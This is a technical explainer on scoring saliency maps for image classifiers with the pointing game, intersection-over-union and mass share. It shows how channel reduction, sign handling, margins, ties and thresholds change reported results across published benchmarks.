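# Scoring saliency maps with the pointing game and intersection-over-union, and what thresholding hides

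## Saliency maps and the regions they are compared with

A saliency map, or attribution map, gives each pixel of an image a number for how much it mattered to one output of a model. Researchers make such maps mostly for image classifiers, display them as heatmaps over the image, and use them to check, for instance, whether a classifier recognises a boat by the hull or by the water around it. Dozens of methods exist for making these maps, and their results often disagree, so the people who build and use them want a score that separates good maps from bad ones. They often get one by comparing the map with a region of the image that someone has marked, such as a box around the boat. The pointing game checks whether the map's highest value lies inside that region. Intersection-over-union (IoU) first turns the map into a mask of selected pixels and then measures how much the mask and the region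 overlap.

### From class scores to a map

An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs one number, a score, for each class it knows. The network in an early paper on these maps, by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, had 1,000 classes and so 1,000 scores, and the highest score decides the predicted class. A last step, the softmax, usually converts the scores $S_c$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

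$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Saliency maps are commonly computed from the class score before it is converted to a probability. Simonyan and colleagues explain why for a related technique, which generates an image typical of a class. The probability of "boat" can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall.

Each class has its own score, so each also has its own map. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) presents one map for "tiger cat", which highlights the cat, and another for "boxer", which highlights the dog.

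Gradient methods measure each pixel's importance using the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel, which is the rate at which the score changes when the pixel changes by a tiny amount. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixel values, the size of each weight would be a fair measure of that pixel's importance. A deep network is far more complicated, but close to any given image it behaves roughly like a weighted sum whose weights are these derivatives. One backward pass computes all of them.

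Raw gradient maps look noisy. To reduce the noise, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed in *SmoothGrad* to add random noise to the image many times, make a gradient map of each noisy copy, and average the maps. They saw little further change beyond 50 copies. They also describe a problem that averaging does not obviously solve. An important feature can have a small derivative because it has pushed the score onto a plateau, where tiny changes to the feature's pixels no longer matter.

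Class-activation methods, of which Grad-CAM is the best known, work further inside the network. A convolutional network turns the image into stacks of small grids called feature maps, each of which registers where some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the grids $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, weights each one by the average derivative $\alpha_k$ of the class score with respect to its cells, adds them up and sets negative results to zero:

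$$L = \max\left(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$$

Grad-CAM produces a coarse map, which for the VGG network is a grid of 14 by 14 cells. Interpolation then enlarges the grid to the size of the image. With VGG's usual input of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels, so any finer detail in the map comes from the interpolation.

Perturbation methods change the image instead of computing gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of the input and recorded how the classifier's output changed. Regions that lower the score most when covered get the highest values in the map. The network has to run once for every covered patch. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their own maps were very similar to occlusion maps and took orders of magnitude less computation.

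The three families measure somewhat different things (the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, the weight of a pattern, the effect of losing a patch), so it is unsurprising that their results differ. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no method is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean that both ranked the features in the same order).

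### What happens to a map before anyone scores it

Researchers rarely score a saliency method's raw output. They first apply a few small operations, each of which can change the result, though papers often describe them in only half a sentence.

A gradient method gives each pixel three values, for red, green and blue, which must first be reduced to one to make a map. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, averaged the three channels when they computed IoU. If a pixel has the values 0.6, −0.5 and −0.1, the largest absolute value is 0.6 but the plain average is 0, so a pixel that is prominent under the first rule can disappear when the channels are averaged. The order of operations also matters, because averaging the absolute values gives 0.4, while taking the absolute value after averaging still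 gives 0.

Using a gradient map as a saliency map requires deciding how to treat negative values. A negative value means that brightening the pixel would lower the class score, but the pixel may still be evidence for the class. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a ball, which has positive gradients when it is white on a dark background and negative ones when it is dark on a bright background, though a classifier may recognise both equally well. Keeping only the positive values would erase the dark ball. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer maps by taking absolute values on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but found the sign useful for handwritten digits, which are always white in their dataset.

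Selvaraju and colleagues keep only the positive values in a Grad-CAM map, reasoning that negative values probably belong to other classes in the image. They report that without this step, the maps sometimes highlight more than the class in question and locate objects less well. Taking absolute values instead would make evidence against the class look like evidence for it.

Gradient maps also tend to have a few pixels with values far above the rest. Smilkov and colleagues cap values at the 99th percentile for display, because otherwise the picture can look almost entirely black. The cap is harmless for display, but it leaves about 1% of the pixels tied for the highest value, some 500 in a 224 by 224 image, so a capped map has no single highest pixel to score.

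Blurring replaces each value with an average of its neighbourhood. Kim and colleagues blur their maps before they select pixels for the IoU mask. Blurring suppresses isolated spikes in favour of clusters, which can move the peak. In a row of eight pixels with the values 0, 10, 0, 0, 6, 6, 6, 0, the second pixel is the highest. Averaging each pixel with its two neighbours lowers the second to 3.3 and leaves the sixth at 6, so the sixth becomes the highest. Blurring also spreads some value across the edge of an object, in both directions.

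Some methods multiply the gradient by the image, which gives sharper maps. But Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black has the value 0, a black object can never show up in the map, however much the classifier depends on it.

The last step is usually to rescale the map to the range 0 to 1, so that maps with different units become comparable. Dividing a non-negative map by its highest value keeps the proportions between pixels. It is also common to subtract the lowest value first, which keeps the order of the pixels but moves the zero point. For example, a signed map with values of −1, 0 and 1 is rescaled to 0, 0.5 and 1, so pixels to which the saliency method gave no importance end up with half the maximum value.

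### Why people compare maps with marked regions

A network's arithmetic can be recorded in full, but every pixel takes part in it, and the record does not show which pixels mattered. Smilkov and colleagues wrote in 2017 that there was no ground truth for scoring maps, and they judged theirs by eye on a random sample of 200 images. Kim and colleagues also describe this lack of ground truth as an obstacle to the whole field.

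Images with marked objects, on the other hand, are plentiful. The ImageNet localisation challenge required competitors to draw boxes around objects, and the organisers checked these against reference boxes. In an early use of saliency maps in the challenge, Simonyan and colleagues derived boxes from the maps of a network trained only on class labels. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. In a contest about finding objects, the reference box is the right answer by definition. When the same box is used to score an explanation, it is a proxy for the pixels that the classifier used, and it may not match them.

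Comparing saliency maps with regions also has a technical argument in its favor. The main alternative is to delete the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how far the prediction falls, which means showing the model images unlike any it saw in training. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, prefer a comparison with object masks partly because it changes neither the image nor the model.

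The region of interest is the part of the image marked by a box or an outline. The two are not interchangeable, because a box nearly always includes some background. A disc, for example, fills only 79% of the square drawn around it. More importantly, regions also differ in how we know they are the right ones.

An expected region is one that people mark because they expect the model to use it. Almost every box in a photograph collection is an expected region. Kim and colleagues give the example of a baseball bat classifier, where the expected region is the bat but the model may depend on the hitter and the glove.

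A verified region is one that a controlled experiment has shown the model uses. Kim and colleagues built the SMERF benchmark to obtain such regions. They generate simple images of a letter and two boxes and label them by a rule that depends only on chosen objects. They train a network on these images, then test it on images that differ in a single object to confirm that it follows the rule.

The masks of Arras and colleagues lie somewhere in between. They come from computer-generated scenes with a uniform background, and the model has to answer a question about each scene, such as the colour of one particular object. The background holds no information, so the answer has to come from the objects, which makes the masks much better grounded than a box in a photograph. But the masks still rest on reasoning about the task rather than on a test of which objects the trained network uses, so they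 are expected regions in the terms above, even though Arras and colleagues call them ground truth.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation of a language model plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. By extension, a saliency map is plausible if it matches what people expect and faithful if it matches what the model does, and it can be either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that evaluation with labels supplied by people tends to measure plausibility, and this warning applies directly to expected regions.

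### Three scores, and one name with two meanings

The pointing game counts a hit when the map's highest value lies inside the region of interest, and the result over many images is the proportion of hits. IoU is the area shared by mask and region, divided by the area that either of them covers. A third score, mass share, does without both the single point and the mask. It is the fraction of the map's total value that lies inside the region:

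$$\text{mass share} = \frac{\text{sum of the values inside the region}}{\text{sum of all values in the map}}$$

Kim and colleagues call it attribution focus level, Arras and colleagues relevance mass accuracy, and it has also appeared as the energy-based pointing game.

Mass share uses every value in the map, so preprocessing affects it in a way that is easy to calculate. For example, a map of 100 pixels might have the value 1 at the 10 pixels of the region, −1 at another 10, and 0 at the remaining 80.

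| Treatment of the map | Sum inside the region | Sum over the map | Mass share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs kept | 10 | 0 | undefined |
| Positive part only | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Absolute values | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Lowest value subtracted, then rescaled to 0–1 | 10 | 50 | 0.2 |

The same output can thus score anything from 0.2 to 1.0. In this example, every row would be a clear hit in the pointing game except the third, where the 10 pixels outside the region tie with the 10 inside.

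The name "pointing game" is used in both a strict and a broad sense. In the strict procedure, which Selvaraju and colleagues describe and credit to Zhang and colleagues, one finds the highest point of the heatmap and counts a hit if it falls on an object of the right class, or a miss if it doesn't. Arras and colleagues use the name in the same way. Kim and colleagues, however, apply it to any evaluation of how well a map locates the expected pixels, and they write that typical pointing game evaluations use IoU. A "pointing game" result of 0.5 might therefore mean that half the maps had their peak in the right place, which is the pointing game proper, or that the average IoU between masks and regions was 0.5.

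Both scores remain current. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists the pointing game, IoU and relevance mass accuracy among the metrics for visual explanations, and classes all three as measures of fidelity, its term for faithfulness. A listing is weak evidence of how often people use a score, and the survey's own comparison of twelve class-activation methods measured fidelity by deleting pixels.

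There is more direct evidence for IoU. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, present a new gradient-based method and score its maps against object outlines from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with segmented objects. They rescale each map to 0–1, turn it into a mask at 19 cut-offs and average the results. On one standard network, their method reached an IoU of 0.16, against 0.13 for SmoothGrad. Much of the case for the method rests on mask scores like this one. Its average lead over the strongest competitor was about 28% on IoU and two related mask scores, but only 0.44% on tests that depend only on how a map ranks the pixels.

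## How the pointing game reduces a map to one point

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced the pointing game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, which proposed a new way of making saliency maps. They wanted to test whether a map made for one class picks out that class in a crowded scene, such as whether the "dog" map of a street photograph peaks on the dog and not on a passer-by. The map did not have to cover the whole dog, so one point per map was enough.

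### The procedure

The pointing game requires a trained classifier and a set of images in which people have marked every object of certain classes. The saliency method produces one map for each class present in an image, so a photograph with a dog and two bicycles yields a "dog" map and a "bicycle" map. Which classes get a map depends on the annotations, not on the classifier's predictions. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 object classes, this came to about 116,000 maps for 40,137 images.

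Scoring looks only at each map's highest pixel. If that pixel lies on a marked object of the class, or within 15 pixels of one, the map is a hit, and otherwise it is a miss. With two bicycles in the picture, a peak on either of them will do. Each class $c$ gets an accuracy,

$$\text{Acc}_c = \frac{\text{hits}_c}{\text{hits}_c + \text{misses}_c}$$

and the final score is the plain average of these accuracies over the classes.

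Averaging accuracy by class keeps common classes from dominating the score. Suppose a test set has 90 maps for people, of which 81 hit, and 10 maps for bicycles, of which 2 hit. Overall, 83% of the maps hit. The class accuracies are 90% and 20%, so the pointing game score is their mean, 55%.

The pointing game needs little processing, which Zhang and colleagues saw as an advantage because it let them compare very different kinds of map more fairly. They still enlarged coarse maps by interpolation and slightly blurred those with pixel-level noise, which raised those methods' scores. For gradient maps, they took the largest absolute value over the colour channels because the mean did worse. They also used held-out images to choose which network layer to read their own maps from.

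The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of method. *There and Back Again* (2020) follows the same protocol and lists the best layer for each of nine methods. The best layer varies with the method and the network. Combining maps from several layers, instead of using the best single layer, changed scores by between −7 and +3 points.

### The 2016 results and the centre of the image

Zhang and colleagues used two collections of photographs, scoring against boxes on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007 and against outlines on COCO. They tested three networks and got the best results with GoogleNet, whose scores (in per cent) are as follows.

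| Method | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Class activation mapping | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Excitation backprop | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

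Layer-wise relevance propagation sends the class score backward through the network, dividing it at each layer among the inputs that contributed to it. Class activation mapping is the predecessor of Grad-CAM. Excitation backprop, the paper's own method, passes a probability from the class down to the image along positive connections only. Its contrastive version makes a second map for "not an elephant" and subtracts it from the map for "elephant", which removes what the two maps share.

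The first row is a baseline that always picks the center of the image, without using a network or a saliency map. It is correct 69.5% of the time on VOC. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1% on another of the three networks, slightly worse than this baseline.

Pointing at the image centre scores well because photographers tend to put their subject there. In the supplementary materials to *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) plotted where objects lay in 8,000 COCO training images resized to 224 by 224 pixels. The average object centre was within about four pixels of the image centre in both directions, and the horizontal positions peaked sharply in the middle.

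Zhang and colleagues made the "difficult" subset because the game is trivial when one large object dominates the image. An image enters the subset for a given class if that class's objects fill less than a quarter of it and at least one other class is present. Without another class in the image, a map that highlights anything that looks like an object would score as well as one that responds to the given class. In this subset, the contrastive method's lead over the centre nearly doubled on VOC, from 15.6 to 29.7 points. On COCO, it grew only from 26.1 to 28.9, presumably because most COCO images already met both conditions.

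The results have held up well when repeated. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, reimplemented the benchmark in different software. On VGG16, their scores for gradient maps and both versions of excitation backprop were within 1.5 points of the originals. On the newer ResNet-50, contrastive excitation backprop scored 90.7% on VOC and Grad-CAM scored 90.4%, which left little room for improvement. On COCO, they scored 58.5% and 57.3%.

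A method can win the pointing game and still be poor at showing how far an object extends. Zhang and colleagues also tested the maps on ImageNet by drawing a box around the higher values of each map and comparing it with a reference box. The contrastive method got 57.0% of the images wrong, against 38.7% for the plain version that it had beaten at pointing. Its maps usually highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, so they can score a hit even though the box drawn from them is too small.

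Some misses are also open to dispute. Zhang and colleagues describe a typical failure in which the map for a sink peaks on the tap, because sinks and taps often appear together. If the classifier does recognise sinks by their taps, the map is faithful but still counts as a miss. The same could happen with any score that relies on an expected region.

### The chance level and the 15-pixel margin

A point chosen at random lands in the region of interest with a probability equal to the region's share of the image:

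$$P(\text{hit}) = \frac{\text{area of the region}}{\text{area of the image}}$$

Over many images, the chance level is the average share of the image that the regions fill. If that share is 60%, random points score 0.6. A point fixed at the centre carries just as little information about the model, but it scores higher than random points when objects tend to lie in the middle. A saliency method's score therefore means little unless it also beats the score of the centre point.

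The 15-pixel margin raises the chance level, proportionally most for small objects. In a 224 by 224 image, a 32 by 32 square covers 1,024 of the 50,176 pixels, or about 2%. Counting every point within 15 pixels of the square as a hit adds a strip along each side (1,920 pixels in all) and a quarter of a disc at each corner (another 707 in all). The target now has 3,651 pixels, or about 7% of the image, so a random point is more than three times as likely to hit it. For a 150 by 150 square, the same margin raises the share only from 45% to 64%.

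Small objects are common. The curve Fong and Vedaldi fitted to the object areas in their COCO sample has a median of about 1,800 pixels, or 3.6% of the image. With the margin added, a square object of that size would cover about 10%.

Zhang and colleagues added the margin because class activation maps were only 7 cells across on the shorter side. On a 224-pixel side, each cell is 32 pixels wide. Once the map is enlarged, its peak tends to lie near the middle of a cell, up to 16 pixels from the cell's edge. The peak could therefore fall in the right cell and still miss a small object at the edge of that cell. A 15-pixel margin roughly makes up for this. But every method gets the same margin, including those whose maps are sharp to the pixel, and *There and Back Again* still used 15 pixels four years later.

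The margin is a fixed number of pixels, so its effect depends on the size of the image when it is scored. It is 4% of the height of an image 375 pixels high, and nearly 7% if the image is 224 pixels high. This may partly explain why Fong and Vedaldi got slightly different results from the original ones after resizing all images to 224 by 224. They traced the difference to the resizing by running Zhang and colleagues' code on the resized images. Squeezing a photograph into a square also changes what the network receives, so the margin may not be the whole explanation. Pointing game scores from two papers are comparable only if the images were the same size.

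### Maps without a single highest point

The rule assumes that a map has one highest pixel, but in several kinds of map, many pixels tie for the highest value. How the scorer handles ties can decide the result. Say 600 pixels are tied and 60 of them lie inside the region. If one tied pixel inside the region is enough, the map is a hit. If the scorer picks a tied pixel at random, the map has a one in ten chance of being a hit. If the scorer averages the positions of the tied pixels, the result is a point in the middle of a patch of tied pixels, or in the gap between two patches, and that point may be inside or outside the region.

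Fong and Vedaldi's method learns a mask that blurs as little of the image as possible while making the class score drop. The mask's values cannot go below 0 or above 1, so many pixels end up exactly at the limit and tie. Fong and Vedaldi averaged over the tied points. The other methods in their comparison had no ties.

The later method of Fong and colleagues made the problem worse. It finds the region of a given size that best preserves the class score when the rest of the image is blurred. The result is close to a binary mask, in which all selected pixels tie. To get a peak, they computed masks of four sizes and blurred their sum with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation was 9% of the image's shorter side (about 20 pixels for a side of 224). The masks covered from 2.5% to 20% of the image for VOC and from 1.8% to 10% for COCO, where the objects are smaller. Their reported 88.9% on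 VOC with ResNet-50 therefore measures the masks and this conversion together, with mask sizes chosen to suit the dataset.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) gives more recent evidence of how much ties can affect scores. It compared methods on ViT-B/16 with 565 test images, using object outlines as the regions. KernelSHAP, which hides different combinations of patches and estimates each patch's contribution to the output, won the pointing game with 0.961. Each image had 80 patches of about 600 pixels, all pixels in a patch had the same value, and a single pixel of the highest patch inside the outline was enough for a hit. When the scorer instead drew one pixel from the highest patch, KernelSHAP fell below a method that had scored 0.855. Its first place, and probably more than ten points of its score, therefore came from the treatment of ties. By mass share, which ties don't affect, KernelSHAP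 was well behind the leaders (0.565 against 0.711 for the best).

### Going on after the first peak

In the standard game, a second object does not affect the score, even if the map highlights it almost as strongly as the first. *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (White, Ngan and colleagues, 2021) explains the classification of chest X-rays with fluid around the lungs. This was a problem there because an X-ray can show several patches of fluid, and any one may be enough for the diagnosis. The paper's method also gives all pixels in a segment the same value, so its maps have no single maximum.

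They changed the game in two ways. They divided the image into 49 equal squares and gave each square the average map value inside it, which resolves most of the ties. Then they went through the squares from the highest value to the lowest until every target had at least one hit, counting a square as a hit if it contained part of a target and a miss otherwise. The score for an image is again hits divided by hits plus misses. For example, if an X-ray has two target patches and the squares come up as a hit on one patch, two misses, and then a hit on the other patch, the score is 2 out of 4.

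Unlike the original, this variant penalises a map that ranks a second target low. But two maps that rank the same number of empty squares ahead of that target can get different scores. Suppose one patch covers nine squares and the other only one. A map that ranks all nine squares first, then an empty square, then the small patch scores 10/11, or 0.91. A map that ranks one square of the large patch first, then an empty square, then the small patch scores only 2/3. Ties can also affect the score. If a map is zero everywhere except on the large patch, the remaining squares are all tied, so the score depends on the order in which the software sorts them.

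The chance level also differs. If the target fills one square, a random order is equally likely to reach it after 1, 2, or up to 49 squares, which scores 1, 1/2, and so on down to 1/49. The average is 0.09, compared with 0.02 for a single random guess. White and colleagues report that their method beat the alternatives, including Grad-CAM, by an average of 27% on 95 annotated X-rays. They designed both the method and the score, but they also reported IoU and acknowledged that each score has counterexamples.

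### Thirteen methods on eight networks

In August 2026, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues published *Does Explainability Transfer?*, a benchmark that includes a large test of the pointing game. They applied 13 saliency methods to 8 networks, using the same 1,000 images from ImageNet-S. ResNet-50 is a conventional convolutional network. The other seven are vision transformers and related designs, which use attention to let distant parts of the image influence each other directly. Two of the methods work only on ViT-B/16, which leaves 11 for ResNet-50.

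The protocol differs from the 2016 one. The maps explain the class that the network predicts, not the annotated one. The protocol takes the absolute values of every map and rescales them to 0–1. The region of interest is the tightest box around the object's outline, and the score is an average over images with no breakdown by class.

These boxes fill 59% of the image on average, so random points should score about 0.59, and they scored 0.61. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods scored at least 0.92, which leaves little room to distinguish them. Grad-CAM got a perfect 1.00 on three networks. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to the test itself, because almost any compact map with its weight near the middle will peak inside a large central box.

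They then scored six of the methods again by mass share, this time inside the exact outline. The outlines fill 18% of the image on average, so an uninformative map would score 0.18. VarGrad is a relative of SmoothGrad that takes the variance of the noisy gradient maps instead of their average. The results for Grad-CAM and VarGrad are as follows.

| Network | Grad-CAM, peak in box | Grad-CAM, mass share in outline | VarGrad, peak in box | VarGrad, mass share in outline |
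|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Chance level | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

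On Swin-B, Grad-CAM scores 1.00 in the pointing game with boxes but 0.51 when the score is the share of the map's mass inside the object's outline. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that the pointing game with boxes badly overstates success, and they treat mass share as the score to rely on. But the second test made two changes, replacing the box with the outline and the peak with the whole map. Separating their effects would also require the share of peaks inside the outline and the mass share inside the box.

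The 0.51 could arise in very different ways. Swin-B gives Grad-CAM a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each 32 pixels wide, so the map spills over the edge of most objects even when it is centred on them. The peak could therefore be on the object in every image while half the map's total value lies outside. Many peaks could also fall in the empty parts of the box, because the outlines cover less than a third of the area of the boxes. The chance level changed too, and 0.51 is the better score relative to chance. It is 2.8 times chance, while 1.00, the highest possible score, is only 1.6 times chance.

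Some evidence suggests that the choice of region alone affects the score a good deal. *Playing the Network Backward* still used the map's peak but checked it against object outlines, and on ViT-B/16 plain gradient maps scored 0.36 and SmoothGrad 0.71. Nishankar and colleagues used boxes and got 0.65 and 0.85 for the same two methods on the same type of network. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different images and different trained copies of the network.

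In Nishankar and colleagues' results, VarGrad equals or beats Grad-CAM on four of the eight networks in the pointing game and on five by mass share. The result changes only on MobileViT, where a clear win for Grad-CAM in the pointing game becomes a tie by mass share. They cite the mass-share result as evidence that Grad-CAM's dominance is largely an artefact of the box, but for this pair of methods, changing the score affected the size of the numbers far more than the ranking.

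The benchmark's finding about failures is more robust. On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM scores 0.55, which is below the score for random points, and its mass share is also not far above chance. The network's last layer responds more evenly across the image, and Nishankar and colleagues think this is why the peak ends up away from the object. Resolution does not seem to be the cause, since the network provides the same 7 by 7 grid as Swin-B. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, falls below chance on three networks, although it scores 0.97 on ResNet-50.

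The ranking of the methods therefore changes a lot from one network to the next, with an average rank correlation of only 0.35 between two networks. Eight networks are few for a statistical comparison, and the only statistically significant differences were that SmoothGrad, which had the best average rank, beat plain gradients and gradients multiplied by the image. The networks also differ in size, from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so it is unclear how much of the variation comes from their design.

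### Where the pointing game is useful

The pointing game needs no threshold, and any rescaling that keeps the pixel values in the same order leaves the result unchanged. Subtracting the lowest value from a map can change its mass share drastically but does not move the peak. When Zhang and colleagues tried their contrastive step on class activation mapping, the map for "not an elephant" was the exact negative of the map for "elephant". Subtracting it doubled every value, so the score stayed at 61.9%.

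Scoring also takes little computation, since it only requires finding the map's maximum and checking its position. Most of the computation goes into making the maps, which took from 21 milliseconds per image for SmoothGrad to 11 seconds for occlusion in the benchmark of Nishankar and colleagues. The check needs only bounding boxes, so it works on many datasets that have no outlines.

Boxes raise the chance level, so the game works best when the objects are small and the image contains something else to point at. On the difficult part of COCO, the centre of the image scores 19.4% and the best method of 2016 scored 48.3%, a difference that lucky positioning cannot easily explain. When the boxes are large and central, a high score is weak evidence that the map's peak is well placed, but a score below chance still clearly indicates that the peak is in the wrong place.

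## How intersection-over-union turns a map into a mask

The pointing game uses only one pixel, so a map that covers a whole dog and a map that marks only the tip of its nose can both score a hit. IoU compares areas. A saliency map gives every pixel a value but doesn't outline a region, so the scorer has to decide where the highlighted area ends before calculating IoU.

### The computation

The SMERF benchmark of Kim and colleagues uses a typical procedure. They average the map over the three colour channels, blur it, and select the $K$ pixels with the highest values, where $K$ is the number of pixels the object occupies. The selected pixels form the binary mask $M$. The score compares this mask with the region of interest $G$:

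$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap G|}{|M \cup G|}$$

The numerator is the number of pixels that the mask and the region share, and the denominator is the number of pixels in at least one of them. Suppose the region has 1,000 pixels, the mask has 800, and they share 600. The union is then 800 + 1,000 − 600 = 1,200 pixels, and the IoU is 600 / 1,200 = 0.5.

In this example the mask misses 400 pixels of the region and includes 200 surplus pixels outside it. Both kinds of error enlarge the denominator:

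$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{shared}}{\text{shared} + \text{missed} + \text{surplus}}$$

IoU therefore penalises a mask for covering too little of the region or too much background. A mask that covers half the region and nothing else scores 0.5, as does one that covers the whole region and an equal area of background, so the score alone does not show which error occurred. The pointing game would count a hit in both cases, provided the peak was inside the region.

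Pixels outside both the mask and the region don't affect IoU. This is the main difference from pixel accuracy, the share of all pixels on which the mask and the region agree. If the object fills a tenth of the image, an empty mask has a pixel accuracy of 90% but an IoU of 0. Myana and colleagues report both scores. On ResNet-101, the weakest of their six methods had an IoU of 0.02 and the strongest 0.16, while their pixel accuracies were 0.63 and 0.66.

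To score a method over many images, one can average the IoU values or compute the share of images with an IoU above some cut-off, usually 0.5. Two methods can have the same average but different shares. If one method scores 0.45 on every image and another scores 0.9 on half the images and 0 on the rest, both average 0.45, but the share above 0.5 is zero for the first and one half for the second.

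### Where the 0.5 cut-off comes from

IoU came to saliency maps from object detection, where a program draws a box around each object it finds and the scorer compares that box with one drawn by a person. Kim and colleagues trace the measure to PASCAL VOC, the detection contest that also supplied photographs for the pointing game, and to the 2016 paper on class activation mapping. In the contest, a box counts as correct if its IoU with the reference box is above 0.5, which leaves room for moderate errors. If the program's box is the right size but a third of its width too far to the left, the two boxes share two thirds of their area and the IoU is exactly 0.5. That limit is sensible for a detector, since a box displaced by less has clearly found the object.

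To test Grad-CAM on the ImageNet localisation challenge, Selvaraju and colleagues turned its maps into boxes. They kept the pixels with at least 15% of the map's maximum value, found the largest connected patch among them, and drew a box around it. They counted an image as an error if either the predicted class or the box was wrong.

By this measure, Grad-CAM had an error of 56.5% when the network had one guess at the class, slightly better than the 57.2% of class activation mapping. With five guesses, class activation mapping did better (45.1% against 46.4%). But the two methods explained different networks. Class activation mapping needs a modified architecture, and the modified network misclassified 33.4% of the images, compared with 30.4% for the standard one. Grad-CAM's small lead with one guess came from the better classifier, not from better boxes. Among the images that each network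 classified correctly on its first guess, the box was right in about 62% of cases for Grad-CAM and 64% for class activation mapping.

Researchers then used the same measure and cut-off to evaluate explanations. Kim and colleagues count a map as correct if its IoU is above 0.5. They call this lenient for their synthetic images but note that it is common on real tasks. In *A generalizable saliency map-based interpretation of model outcome*, Thakur and Fischmeister (2020) likewise consider an explanation good if it scores 50% or more. They call the score the "pointing game", and their definition refers to the "area" of the saliency map without giving a threshold for determining it.

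That omission matters more for a saliency map than for a detector. A detector's box already has a definite area, so an IoU of 0.5 means the same thing for every detector. The area of a thresholded map depends on the threshold, so the threshold also affects how hard it is to reach 0.5.

### Rules for choosing the pixels

The 15% rule for Grad-CAM sets the threshold at 15% of the map's maximum. Multiplying every value by the same positive number leaves the mask unchanged, but adding or subtracting a constant can change it. For example, if the values run from 0.4 to 1, the threshold is 0.15 and every pixel passes. If the scorer first subtracts the lowest value, only pixels that originally had at least 0.49 pass.

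A threshold set at a fraction of the maximum also works badly when the highest pixel is an outlier. If one noisy pixel doubles the maximum, the threshold doubles too, and the mask may lose most of its pixels even though the rest of the map has not changed. Gradient maps are prone to this because they have isolated spikes, while Grad-CAM maps are relatively safe because they are smooth enlargements of a coarse grid.

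There is no standard fraction. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 and used the best one for each method. This is fairer than using one value for maps with very different distributions, but it uses the annotated boxes to choose the threshold, so the result is a best case. Averaging over these 19 thresholds, as Myana and colleagues do, avoids the choice but gives equal weight to thresholds that leave almost nothing in the mask.

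Their results suggest how much the distribution of values can matter under such a rule. IDGI, the method with an IoU of 0.02 on ResNet-101, weights pixels by their squared gradients, which widens the gap between the highest values and the rest. Yet on the same network it ranked first of the six methods in two of the three tests that depend only on the order of the pixels. The comparison is indirect, because those tests measure how the prediction changes when pixels are added or removed, not overlap with the object. Still, a mask that is nearly empty at most of the 19 thresholds would explain the low IoU better than a poor ranking of the pixels would.

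A percentile threshold avoids the problem of outliers because it depends only on the order of the pixels. White and colleagues select the pixels above the map's 70th percentile, normally 30% of the image. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, October 2026), a paper on explaining video classifiers, selects the top 25% of pixels across all frames of a clip and compares them with the boxes around hands and objects in those frames.

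Thresholding at a percentile and selecting a fixed share of pixels give different masks when many pixels tie. If a map is positive on 10% of the image and zero elsewhere, its 70th percentile is zero, so only the positive pixels lie above it. Selecting 30% of the image would require adding another 20% from pixels with zero saliency.

Either way, the size of the mask depends little on the size of the object. If a patch of fluid fills 5% of an X-ray and the mask fills 30%, the IoU cannot exceed 5/30, or 0.17, even if the mask covers the whole patch. The mask can also be too large for the area where the map concentrates its attribution. Trędowicz and colleagues found that half of the total attribution in their maps fell on 1.9% of the cells in the videos they used for this test. A mask covering 25% of the cells is about 13 times as large, so most of its cells received comparatively little attribution.

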